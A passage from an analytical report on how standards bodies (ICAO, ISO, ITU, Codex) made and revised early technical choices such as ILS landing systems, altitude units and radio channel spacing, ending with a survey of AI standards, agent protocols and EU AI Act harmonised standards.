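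ICAO's members met in Montreal in 1995 and kept ILS as an international standard "for the foreseeable future", as Daly reported in Flight International. They encouraged MLS only where an airport needed it and it made economic sense, and supported more research on satellites. Airlines secured a recommendation that countries give five years' notice before switching off an existing system. ICAO (2003) later explained that its members had not thought it realistic to move to any single global system.

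### Landing systems in 2026

ILS is still the usual way to land an airliner in poor visibility 77 years after ICAO adopted it, and nearly all Category III landings use it. Satellite approaches now guide aircraft down to 200 feet at many runways, and the United States has more of these than ILS approaches. Some airports also have a ground station that sends corrections to nearby aircraft, and Frankfurt has used one for Category II landings since 2022.

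Satellite signals are weak and easy to jam, so airports have a reason to keep ILS. In 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month because interference had disrupted GPS, which the airport's approaches depended on.

MLS has almost disappeared from civil airports, but it remains in ICAO's rules, and someone who read only the rules would think it was in regular use. In March 2026 the Council adopted new definitions of terms for satellite and other area navigation. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), from Fiji's aviation regulator, lists about thirty resulting edits to passages on MLS, including worked examples of how to code a curved approach.

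### Costly lock-in or a lucky escape?

The clearest drawback of ILS is at busy airports in fog, where controllers have to leave much larger gaps between aircraft so that one does not distort the beam for the next. Evans reported that this cut landings on a British runway from about 30 an hour to about 10. MLS could restore the normal rate, but only if most aircraft had it.

Suppose the gap before each landing is 6 minutes if the aircraft uses ILS and 2 minutes if it uses MLS, and the two kinds arrive in random order.

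| Share of aircraft with MLS | Average gap | Landings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 25% | 5 minutes | 12 |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 15 |
| 75% | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 100% | 2 minutes | 30 |

Equipping the first half of the aircraft recovers only a quarter of the lost landings, while equipping the last quarter recovers half. An airline that equips early therefore pays the full cost of its equipment, but most of the benefit depends on other airlines equipping too, unless controllers give its aircraft priority. ICAO acknowledged in 2003 that, partly for this reason, letting airports keep ILS indefinitely would limit the gains from its successors. This supports the view that ILS was locked in.

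But switching to MLS may not have been worth the money. London's Heathrow airport had heavy traffic and fog, and Evans cites estimates of about $20 million for its MLS ground equipment and $20 million to $50 million for British Airways' receivers. If Heathrow had 50 hours of thick fog a year and each lost landing cost $5,000, restoring the full landing rate would have saved $5 million a year. The investment would have taken 8 to 14 years to pay off, even if every other airline had bought receivers too. Most airports have less traffic or less fog, so the case for switching there would have been weaker.

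The other reading is that the delays saved aviation from adopting a successor that was already out of date. An editorial in FlightGlobal after the Montreal meeting called MLS "little more than a more flexible (and more expensive) ILS", while satellites were meant to combine navigation and landing in one system. But satellite landing took much longer than its supporters expected. IATA (2003), the airlines' association, recalled that the 1995 strategy had assumed satellite Category II and III landings by 2005, and now thought them unlikely before 2015. Some Europeans had already given 2015 as the date in 1995. An MLS network completed in 1998 could therefore have been used for decades.

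Abandoning MLS was probably right for most airports, mainly because ILS served them well enough and less because a better system was about to arrive. The delay was worse for a few busy, foggy airports. They could still install MLS after 1995, and Heathrow did, but it switched the system off in 2017. This suggests that even there the gain was too small to justify keeping a second system.

Airlines also had less need for a single landing system once manufacturers developed the multi-mode receiver, which can handle ILS, satellite signals and, in some versions, MLS. The pilot sees the same display with each. Aircraft can use different systems at different airports, though airlines still have to pay for each capability.

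### Feet, knots and metres

ICAO first adopted standards for units of measurement in April 1948. They now cover quantities ranging from altitude to engine oil consumption. Since 1981 they have been mainly metric, with three officially temporary exceptions: the foot for heights, the knot for speed and the nautical mile for long distances.

ICAO's *Units of Measurement to be Used in Air and Ground Operations* (2010) has a chapter on ending the use of these three units, but its table of termination dates lists all three as "not established". ICAO says it kept them because they are widely used and an uncoordinated change could be dangerous. That edition still seems to be current. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, aligned its rules with it in July 2026, and CAAM's *Units of Measurement to be Used in Air and Ground Operations* (2026) lists the chapter on ending the use of these units among its additions.

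Mixing feet and metres can put aircraft dangerously close together. An aircraft at 33,000 feet is only 58 metres above one at 10,000 metres, and controllers normally keep aircraft at least 300 metres apart vertically at that height. Everyone in the same airspace therefore has to use compatible levels. Countries could change one region at a time, but aircraft would have to climb or descend a little at each boundary.

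The Soviet Union and China used metres for altitude. In November 2011 Russia and several of its neighbours switched to feet for high-altitude flight, although ICAO's standard had metres as the main unit and feet as a temporary alternative. China still assigns heights in metres. Its controllers may clear an airliner to 10,100 metres, and the crew looks up the matching level and flies at 33,100 feet. Aircraft arriving from a country that uses the 33,000-foot level have to climb 100 feet.

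Mixing units can cause fatal accidents. In 1999 a Korean Air cargo aircraft was climbing out of Shanghai with clearance to 1,500 metres, about 4,900 feet. The first officer told the captain that the clearance was for 1,500 feet, and the captain pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed, killing the three people on board and five on the ground. The accident supports using one set of units, but either feet or metres would have prevented the confusion.

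ICAO did set a firm end date for another non-SI unit, the bar, which measures pressure. One millibar (a thousandth of a bar) equals one hectopascal, the unit that replaced it, so pilots and forecasters could keep the same numbers and change only the name. Replacing the foot would require new charts, altimeter displays and training worldwide, with little benefit to people who already use it safely. The foot looks locked in, but the argument that keeping it is a costly mistake is weak.

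### Three channels in the space of one

Pilots still talk to controllers by amplitude modulation (AM), in which the strength of the radio wave follows the sound of the voice. Kitplanes' *VHF Com* dates AM speech between aircraft and the ground to 1915. Since the 1940s, regulators have made room for more conversations by narrowing the channels. According to the American business aviation association (NBAA, 2015), channels were 200 kilohertz apart until 1947, then 100, then 50 from 1954. The spacing fell to 25 kilohertz in the 1970s, and Europe began using 8.33 kilohertz in 1999.

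Channels could become narrower because radios became more precise. Early radios drifted off their frequencies and needed wide gaps, but stable modern radios can use channels 8.33 kilohertz wide. An AM signal takes up twice the highest frequency of the sound it carries, so speech cut off at 2,500 hertz needs 5 kilohertz. Halving the channel width again would leave about 4.2 kilohertz, which is too little.

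The change is also compatible with old channels. Ofcom's *Understanding 8.33kHz transmit/receive frequencies and their specific channel number* shows how a channel at 118.025 megahertz is split into three, with the middle one still at 118.025. New radios can use both widths, so controllers could convert one channel at a time. Old radios work less well after channels are narrowed. When the United States moved to 25-kilohertz channels, the FAA's *AC 90 50D* warned owners of 50-kilohertz radios to expect interference from neighbouring channels.

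A digital system could have carried more conversations, and the Montreal meeting of 1995 supported one as the long-term solution. But AM probably survived mainly because an aircraft with only a digital radio could not talk to a controller with only AM, so both sides would have needed two systems for years. AM also makes it easier to notice when two people transmit at once, because listeners usually hear a squeal, whereas with some other methods the stronger signal hides the weaker one. Pilots on a channel can also hear one another, which Despérier (2025), in *Revisiting VHF DSB-AM Frequency planning criteria*, calls a "party line" that helps them understand the traffic around them. A digital system could offer that too, so the party line doesn't fully explain why AM survived.

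Europe had the strongest need for more channels because it has many countries and heavy traffic in a small area. Its conversion took almost twenty years.

| Date | Requirement for 8.33-kilohertz radio |
|---|---|
| 1999 | First use, above about 24,500 feet |
| March 2008 | Civil aircraft above about 19,500 feet |
| November 2013 | All new radios on sale must have it |
| January 2018 | Most aircraft below that height too |
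| End of 2018 | Controllers convert most remaining channels |

The airlines and air traffic services that most needed the channels paid first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1079/2012* (2012) noted that their earlier spending had made the later, low-altitude stage much cheaper. It also acknowledged that owners of light aircraft flying by sight would face "considerable cost with limited operational benefits". Buying and fitting a radio for such an aircraft cost a few thousand euros. If 50,000 owners each spent €3,000, they would pay €150 million in total, mostly to benefit other people's flights.

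In return, the number of possible channels rose from 760 to 2,280, and NBAA reported that without the added channels Europe would have fallen about 30 percent short of its future needs. The ATM Master Plan lists the emergency frequency among the exceptions to the narrower spacing, so an aircraft with an old radio can still call for help. In 2015 Europe was the only region that had adopted the narrower spacing, so American pilots could keep their old radios if they did not fly there.

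### Rules, procedures and manuals

ICAO can change some technical details more easily than others because it divides them among several kinds of document. An annex to the Chicago Convention contains Standards and Recommended Practices, and may also contain appendices, notes and attachments. Appendices have the same force as the provisions they support, while notes and attachments provide only information or guidance.

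| Text | What it asks of states | How ICAO changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Conform, or report a difference | Two-thirds vote of the Council, after consulting states |
| Recommended Practices | Try to conform | The same |
| Attachments to annexes | Take them as guidance | Council approval |
| Procedures for Air Navigation Services | Apply them, and publish significant differences | Council approval, without the formal adoption process |
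| Manuals and handbooks | Take them as guidance | Publication by ICAO's staff, usually with advice from an expert panel |

The Procedures for Air Navigation Services contain operating methods that are too detailed for an annex, likely to change often, or not yet mature enough to become Standards. They specify, for example, which words controllers and pilots should use on the radio. Manuals explain how to apply the rules and can be more detailed still.

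ICAO has used these layers to loosen earlier choices. Its 1995 landing strategy is in an attachment, so the strategy guides countries without committing them to a system. According to an ICAO summary, the organization also removed provisions for the old 100- and 50-kilohertz channels from Annex 10, its annex on aviation communications, and referred readers to a handbook for frequency planning.

ICAO has found it harder to move signal specifications out of the Standards. The 1995 strategy introduced general performance criteria that any landing system might meet, in the hope of making room for new technology. By 2003 ICAO had concluded that these criteria were useful for drafting but did not replace detailed standards for each system. An aircraft can land safely with a new system only if its receiver can interpret the exact signal the airport sends.

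Putting a rule in a handbook doesn't ensure that anyone will revise it, either. ICAO's frequency handbook sets how far apart two groups of aircraft must be to use the same radio channel. In crowded areas, an unwanted transmitter must be at least five times as far from a pilot as the wanted one. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the unwanted signal should be 25 times (about 14 decibels) weaker. Despérier, who works for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, compared this rule with a more realistic model of how radio waves travel and found it too cautious by 1 or 2 decibels for aircraft within radio line of sight of each other, and by as much as 6 or 7 for those beyond the horizon.

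He explained that many of these rules date from decades ago, when planners lacked computers and needed simple calculations. The handbook did not give the reasons for the rules, so it was hard for later engineers to know what they could safely change.

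## What the case histories show when compared

The table lists twelve early choices from the four bodies. For choices still in use, it gives their age in 2026, so their full life will be longer. The cost column covers equipment, software and training, but not committee meetings. The foot doesn't quite fit, because ICAO's 1981 rules kept it only as a temporary exception.

| First-round choice | Years survived | Known cost of change | Who paid, or would have | Too much or too little? |
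|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital speech coding, ITU, 1972 | 54 so far | No total; new telephones at both ends | Callers and networks | Slightly too little: two coding laws |
| Leap-second limit, ITU, 1972 | 55, ending in 2027 | No total; altered satellites and software | A few specialised operators | Too much: a very tight limit |
| Certificate fields, ITU, 1988 | 8 | No total; new software | Software makers and certification authorities | Too little: missing fields |
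| ATM cell, ITU, 1989 | 37 so far, now marginal | No total; new switches | Network operators | Too little: no way to vary the length |
| Container width, ISO, 1968 | 58 so far | Never changed; new ships and cranes | Shipowners, ports and hauliers | About right |
| OSI protocols, ISO, 1980s | Never in general use | No total; unused products | Governments and computer makers | Both: many options, no common one |
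| ISO 9001's compulsory procedures, 1987 | 28, most gone after 13 | No total; retraining and audits | Certificate holders | Too much |
| Sardine names, Codex, 1978 | 48 so far | Little; Europe changed its own rule | European canners | Slightly too little: an ambiguous phrase |
| Follow-up formula, Codex, 1987 | 36 | No total; 13 years of talks | Delegations, and perhaps infants | Too little: one rule for two age groups |
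| ILS, ICAO, 1949 | 77 so far | $6.7 billion in the US (1988 forecast) | Mostly aircraft owners | About right |
| Foot for altitude, ICAO, 1981 | 45 so far | No total; new charts, displays and training | Airlines and states | About right |
| AM voice radio, ICAO | Older than ICAO, still in use | A few thousand euros per light aircraft for narrower channels | Aircraft owners | About right |

### How long the choices lasted

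Interfaces and dimensions have lasted longest in the table, but much of their lead comes from starting earlier. A choice made in 1987 can't be more than 39 years old. The formula standard lasted 36 of those 39 years, and the sardine rule has lasted all 48 years since it was adopted.

Recipes can therefore last almost as long as interfaces, though for a different reason. No one's equipment depended on the formula standard, but it lasted because Codex was slow to agree on a new one. Most of ISO 9001's compulsory procedures were dropped much sooner, under a system that requires every certificate holder to move to the new edition by a fixed date.

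Interface standards also have some of the shortest lives. Neither OSI nor MLS came into general use. Network effects would produce both extremes, since they help widely used standards last and make it harder for little-used ones to spread. Interfaces probably outlast safety limits and recipes only if they gain enough early users.

The shipping container shows how complete that early win can be. Egyedi's *The Standardized Container* reports that in 1990 only 1.6 percent of the world's containers departed from ISO's heights and lengths. When ISO's committee discussed a larger box, its members treated national road rules as "soft" restrictions and the fit with lifting equipment as a "hard" one, although only the road rules were law. They may have been too optimistic about the road rules, which a later worldwide survey listed among the reasons to reject the larger box.

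### What change cost, and who paid

The table gives a total cost only for ILS, and that is a forecast for a change that never happened. It is easier to say who paid. In most cases it was the people who owned equipment or held certificates, and they often received only part of the benefit. For example, an airline that bought an MLS receiver would have shortened the queue for every other airline. By contrast, each company that replaced ATM got cheaper capacity for its own network whatever the others did.

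Keeping an old technical choice also has disadvantages, but they are easy to overlook because each user is affected only slightly. IETF's *Additional WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interoperability* describes what happens when a browser calls a telephone that lacks the modern coding method. Either both ends use the older G.711 or equipment along the way converts the speech. For one common mobile method, conversion usually lowers listeners' ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, a drop too small to make many callers buy a new telephone.

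### Additions and replacements

Additions to existing standards have succeeded more often than replacements. Taller containers, certificate extensions, narrower radio channels and satellite approaches all came into use alongside what was already there, while the intended replacements, MLS, OSI and the wider container, failed.

Some additions also failed. G.711.1 improved the sound of ordinary digital speech but seems to have attracted few users. According to Egyedi, ISO's committee added two very short containers to its list in 1963, then dropped them because they were too small for Atlantic traffic. The committee also worked on separate series of containers for Europe's railways and the Soviet Union, but neither became a lasting standard. By contrast, shipping lines on the North Atlantic were already using the 8½-foot height when the United States proposed it in 1969. An addition has a better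 chance if people want it enough to use it before it is standardized.

The room a standard leaves for later additions also has to work when someone needs it. Thomson and Pauly argue in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* that engineers can change an internet protocol only if they regularly use its extension mechanisms. Otherwise, programmers may write software that fails when it receives anything unfamiliar, and nobody will notice the fault until there are too many copies to fix.

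In three successful replacements, someone could set a date that users believed: ARPA moved its network to TCP/IP in 1983, ISO moves certificate holders to each new edition of ISO 9001, and governments have replaced the leap-second limit. ATM's successors needed no date because each company that bought them benefited. MLS had neither advantage, since airlines doubted the deadline and gained little by equipping alone. A replacement probably needs either a credible date or a benefit to each adopter acting alone. An addition can succeed without either, but it reduces the pressure to change the original. European operators that use slightly wider boxes on short routes, for example, have less reason to press ISO for a new width.

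### Legal weight added later

The evidence that legal weight slows revision is mixed. Codex took about as long to revise its formula standard under WTO rules as it had taken to write the original, which governments were then free to ignore. A revision should perhaps be quicker than a first draft, so the law may have caused some delay, but the growing market for formula also gave delegates more to argue about.

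Legal weight seems to slow revision most when a second body has to act before the new text can take effect. A treaty conference had to consider the change to the leap second because the ITU's radio treaty referred to the committee's text. ISO's committee on medical devices has a similar difficulty because American regulators have written one edition of its standard into their rules. ICAO's standards, on the other hand, have had legal force from the start, and adopting one usually takes about two years. The WTO agreements refer to Codex standards in general rather than to a specific edition, but they may still slow Codex by giving its members more to lose.

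### A verdict on each body

Codex specified too much in its early decades. This is the firmest of the four verdicts, because the officials at the 1991 Rome conference reached it themselves and Codex then acted on it. It applies to the recipes as a group, though the sardine and formula standards also left out distinctions that later mattered.

ISO specified too much in two of its three cases. That conclusion is firm for ISO 9001, because ISO later removed the compulsory procedures, but tentative for OSI, because participants still disagree about why it failed. The container committee specified less. Egyedi reports that it decided early on to leave materials out of the standard, which ended an argument between Americans who favoured aluminium and Europeans who favoured steel.

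The ITU's main fault was leaving too little room for change in its standards, most clearly in the ATM cell and the first certificates. The leap-second limit left too much room for change, though it suited navigators in 1972. The evidence for this judgment is fairly strong for ATM and certificates but weak for the ITU as a whole, because it has published thousands of other standards.

The ATM decision also looks worse in hindsight. In *Installed base momentum*, the internet engineer Brian Carpenter (2023) recalled a 1991 study which found that cells carrying about 50 bytes would be the worst fit for the internet's mix of packet sizes. By that measure, the compromise of 48 bytes was worse than either side's proposal. But the study appeared two years after the decision, and Carpenter was describing it from memory three decades later.

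ICAO specified about the right amount of detail, since it found no workable substitute for detailed signal specifications. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence at best, because detail is especially hard to avoid in standards for radio signals and units. A review of ICAO's rules on log books or pilots' licences might lead to a different conclusion.

### The limits of case evidence

Most of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a standards body makes 100 early choices and 20 of them last fifty years. If historians write about half of the survivors and one in twenty of the others, readers will find ten long-lived choices and four short-lived ones. They will conclude that 71 percent of early choices last, when the true figure is 20 percent.

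Choosing cases by their outcome can also suggest a false cause. Scholars had concluded that controlling labour helped economic growth, because countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had grown fast while their governments kept tight control of labour. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) tested this claim by scoring developing countries on labour repression and comparing the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth in East Asia, but for 7 percent in a much larger sample, where more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

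ILS, the container and digital speech are all interfaces with large installed bases. Someone who studied only these three could wrongly conclude that an interface standard is sure to last once a committee has published it. OSI and MLS are counterexamples, but both are famous failures, and the comparison still leaves out standards that disappeared without a public fight.

Selection bias would still be a problem if the conclusions were limited to these twelve cases. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, argues that researchers should worry about it even if they don't want to generalise. It also notes that scholars often disagree without realising that they have different outcomes in mind. That could easily happen with a standard like MLS, which survives in ICAO's rules but has almost disappeared from civil airports.

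Better rules for choosing cases would help. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested such rules on simulated data and found that some identify the right cause much more reliably than others. Faveri and colleagues sensibly chose four sectors that differed in period, field and outcome. They acknowledged concentrating on Europe and North America and simplifying long histories. Even so, they concluded that connecting systems after they have become entrenched takes "exponentially more effort" than setting standards early. Without comparable cost figures, four case histories can show that delay was sometimes expensive, but not how fast the expense grows.

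Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice, and the alternatives people imagine may never have been available. In 1963 the Dutch delegation proposed a container 2.5 metres wide, about 6 centimetres wider than the American design. Egyedi reports that the opponents, including the United States, Britain and Japan, would accept this only if containers were no longer than 30 feet. The supporters gave up the extra width to keep the 40-foot length. The real alternative was therefore a wider but much shorter container, and it is hard to say whether shippers would have been better off with it.

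*The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) recommends moving away from historical case studies towards simulations, experiments and the study of counterfactuals. That is good advice for testing whether a particular cause can produce lock-in, but case histories are still needed to find out what people had built and who would have had to replace it.

Cost forecasts need particular care. The extra $5.1 billion that aircraft owners were expected to spend on MLS was the difference between two larger forecasts. In one of them, according to GAO, an FAA contractor expected owners to spend $10.1 billion on ILS equipment through 2004 even if nothing changed. A 10 percent error in that figure would have changed the difference by about a fifth. The FAA's 1992 estimate of $2.6 billion also left out new runway and approach lights, which GAO put at between $259 million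 and $1.1 billion.

Both sides had an interest in the result. The FAA was promoting MLS. It chose some sites because airlines had verbally promised to buy receivers, but government inspectors found less support than the FAA believed it had. The airlines' association, whose members would have had to pay, wanted ILS to remain the main American system.

### Why documents change while choices stay

The cases fit the laboratory experiments fairly well once we account for switching costs. Browser makers could add Opus through a software update, so they were almost as free to switch as the students who changed platforms at no cost. Airlines that refused to buy MLS receivers were more like the sellers who turned down the new payment method because of its fee.

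The statistics record short lives because they count documents. Like MPEG-2 video, the container standard is an example. ISO's *Series 1 freight containers* (2020) is the seventh edition, and ISO amended it in 2022. It replaced the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *Series 1 Freight Containers Classification (ISO 668:2020)*, but the container width it specifies dates from 1968.

A compatible addition to a standard requires only new wording. ISO had to amend its container standard to admit the 45-foot container, for example, but no one had to scrap a 40-foot one. A standard with a large installed base may therefore get frequent new editions because its users want improvements that leave their equipment usable.

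The main text of the ITU's G.711 is still *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (1988). The ITU put later additions in separate documents, including a method for hiding lost packets in 1999 and one for filling silences in 2000. ISO and the ITU both kept the original choice and added to it, but ISO's catalogue shows a series of short-lived editions while the ITU's shows one old text, which makes survival figures for the two bodies hard to compare.

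Frequent revision isn't good evidence of use, either. Few people seem to have adopted ITU's *Wideband embedded extension for G.711 pulse code modulation* (2008), yet it had a new edition by 2012 and an amendment in 2014.

Keeping one choice fixed can also make other changes easier. Egyedi calls the container a "gateway" between transport systems, because ships, trains and lorries can develop separately as long as they carry the same box. The first container ships held the equivalent of about 500 twenty-foot boxes, and by the 1990s the largest held more than 4,000. Shipowners could build the larger ships without hauliers having to buy new lorries, as they would have if the container's width had changed.

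## AI standards now being written

Most of the AI standards now in committee set out how organisations should manage or test AI systems, much as ISO 9001 does for quality management. Unlike the shipping container standard, few of them fix a format that two products must share. Companies are writing shared formats for AI themselves, mostly outside the formal bodies.

### The ISO/IEC committee

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC run as part of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) dates SC 42's first meeting to April 2018. SC 42's chair and secretariat are American, and the chair's term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

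The committee's list of standards has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 6 published standards and 22 in development. By July 2026 there were 44 published and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

A majority of member countries must approve a project before drafting starts. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that a working group of experts then writes the first draft, and every member country comments on later drafts through a national committee. SC 42's best-known text, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, took more than four years. An advisory group began studying the idea in October 2019, the committee approved the project a year later, and ISO published the standard in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through the drafting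 period.

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. The committee's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, appeared in July 2022, so it is due for review by 2027. The management standard is due for review by 2028.

### The ITU and IEEE

The ITU's AI standards mostly concern networks, health and multimedia. Recommendation Y.3172 (2019), for example, names the parts of a machine-learning system inside a mobile network, from the source of the data to the equipment that acts on the result, but operators can choose any learning method. In 2024 the ITU counted more than 100 published AI standards and about 120 in preparation, but many of these are about how telephone networks use AI, not AI in general.

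The engineers' association IEEE has concentrated on ethics. Its standard 7000, from 2021, sets out steps for designers to find out what users and other affected people value and turn those values into requirements. Designers still have to decide which values take priority. ISO and the IEC adopted the text in 2022 under their own number. An IEEE standard becomes inactive after ten years unless the association revises it, so the association has until 2031 to revise this one.

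### What the texts fix

The Luxembourg data sheet lists 24 SC 42 projects as major, counting each series as one project. The table groups them by purpose, based on their titles. This grouping is rough because some projects serve more than one purpose.

| What the text fixes | Number of projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and classifications | 4 | ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary |
| Data and content formats | 3 | ISO/IEC 25870, data for reporting incidents |
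| Test methods | 4 | ISO/IEC 4213, performance measurement |
| Numerical limits | 0 | None |
| Management processes and guidance | 13 | ISO/IEC 42001, management system |

The vocabulary standard defines more than 100 terms for use in other standards, but it doesn't specify which AI systems should be regulated. It describes an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The wording about objectives matches a definition adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition to cover "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU's AI Act uses that version. The newer wording better fits a system that picked up an aim during training without anyone specifying it. Both definitions are now in use, and other SC 42 standards already depend on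 the older one. In April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make the vocabulary free of charge, which would help it spread further.

The most developed content format comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its specification fixes how a picture or video carries a record of where it came from. The record contains statements, such as which program made the image, and a digital fingerprint that ties them to the file. The maker signs it using an X.509 certificate, a format from 1988 that also secures websites. Companies can define new kinds of statement, and viewers must decide which signers to trust. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. Demand for such formats is likely to grow, because the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way,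 though it does not prescribe a format. Since 2 December 2026 this requirement has applied to certain systems that were on the market before August.

JTC 1 recently revised a data format that was already in wide use. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) reports that more than 1.4 billion passports from nearly 140 states carry biometric data in the first-generation format. The revised format, which becomes mandatory from 2030, has a built-in way to add features without breaking older passport readers.

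Test standards specify how to calculate a score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour. A program that calls every scan healthy is right 98 percent of the time but finds no tumours. A program that finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 50 healthy scans is right only 94.8 percent of the time, though most doctors would prefer it. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out how to calculate and report such measures for programs that sort things into classes. Users choose which measure matters, which data to test on and what score is good enough. SC 42 is now writing a successor that also covers other tasks, such as recommendations.

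No title on the list suggests a numerical limit, so the nearest example comes from legislation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission had to explain in separate guidelines which computing counts towards this threshold. It can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, which makes it easier to correct than most numbers set in law.

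Like ISO 9001, the management standard requires internal audits and management reviews. It also requires a company to have an AI policy and to assess how its systems affect people and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two firms that sell software for screening job applicants could both be certified even if one firm's software wrongly rejects 1 in 100 good candidates and the other's rejects 1 in 10.

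### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to such tools. Ten AI applications and fifty tools could need 500 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 60 with one, because each application and each tool needs a single connector. This gives MCP a strong network effect, which most SC 42 standards lack.

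MCP specifies how a tool lists its functions and the inputs each one takes, and how requests and replies are laid out. Developers decide what their tools do, and the application controls whether an agent can use them. The application and the tool first agree on a version of the protocol, much as devices in an internet call agree on a way of encoding speech.

MCP went through four dated versions in just over a year. The March 2025 version let a program bundle several requests into one message, and the June 2025 version removed that feature, a faster reversal than any ISO committee could make. Such reversals will probably get harder as more software depends on the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through it.

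Google published a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass work to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" with its address, skills and login method. Other agents can send it tasks and follow their progress without seeing how it does the work.

Google and Anthropic no longer run their protocols alone. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Governments and national standards institutes have no vote on either protocol.

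In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 acknowledged "significant competition" from industry groups and open-source projects, which people see as faster and which mostly publish their specifications for free. It responds with a procedure that lets 18 approved organisations submit finished specifications for adoption as ISO/IEC standards. A sister organisation of the Linux Foundation used this procedure to submit a format for listing a program's components, and the format became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. MCP or A2A could take the same route. National bodies would then vote on a design that companies had already built into their products, and would find it hard to ask for more than small changes.

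### Standards for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives some standards much more legal weight than ISO can. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but then has to show that it meets the law's requirements.

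To give a text this status, the Commission first asks CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for a standard. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes it, and the national members approve it. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the text against the law and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

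JTC 21 began work in June 2021, according to the European Commission, and has a Danish secretariat. In July 2026 it had 18 published documents and 35 in development, not all of them for the Act. The standards for the Act are very late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission asks for standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission extends the missed deadline to August 2025, which the committee also misses |
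| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow a faster procedure |
| June 2026 | Formal vote closes on the first standard, EN 18286 |
| July 2026 | EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

Adam Leon Smith, who has led a joint working group at SC 42, attributed the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* notes that the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed those rules by 16 months for listed uses and by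 a year for regulated products.

The faster procedure lets CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote if the earlier public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two bodies called the procedure "exceptional and temporary". The first edition is openly provisional, but a company that builds its processes around it may soon have to redo them. The committee does not seem to have used the faster procedure for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records a formal vote that closed on 11 June.

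EN 18286 covers the quality management system of a company that provides AI systems. It applies to every sector and belongs to a set of related standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Most of that set was unfinished in July 2026, when JTC 21 was still drafting its standards on risk management, event logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and the quality of datasets. A provider can therefore set up an approved system for managing risks before the committee has decided what good risk management involves.

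The Commission could have tried to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead. But in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, its Joint Research Centre explained that it wanted standards that deal with risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO's management standards start from an organisation's own objectives. JTC 21 also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). A company that sells worldwide may now need both the European and the ISO systems, though they overlap.

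Citation also makes revision slower. The Commission cites a particular edition, so a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked and cited it. For EN 18286 that step took about three months, from adoption on 12 July to entry into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That is short compared with the American rule-making that delays the medical device standard, but the Commission had only one text to check.

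General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. These models include the most capable ones, but the Commission points companies to a less formal text, a code of practice. The code can help companies show compliance but, as European Parliament Research explains, does not create a presumption of conformity.

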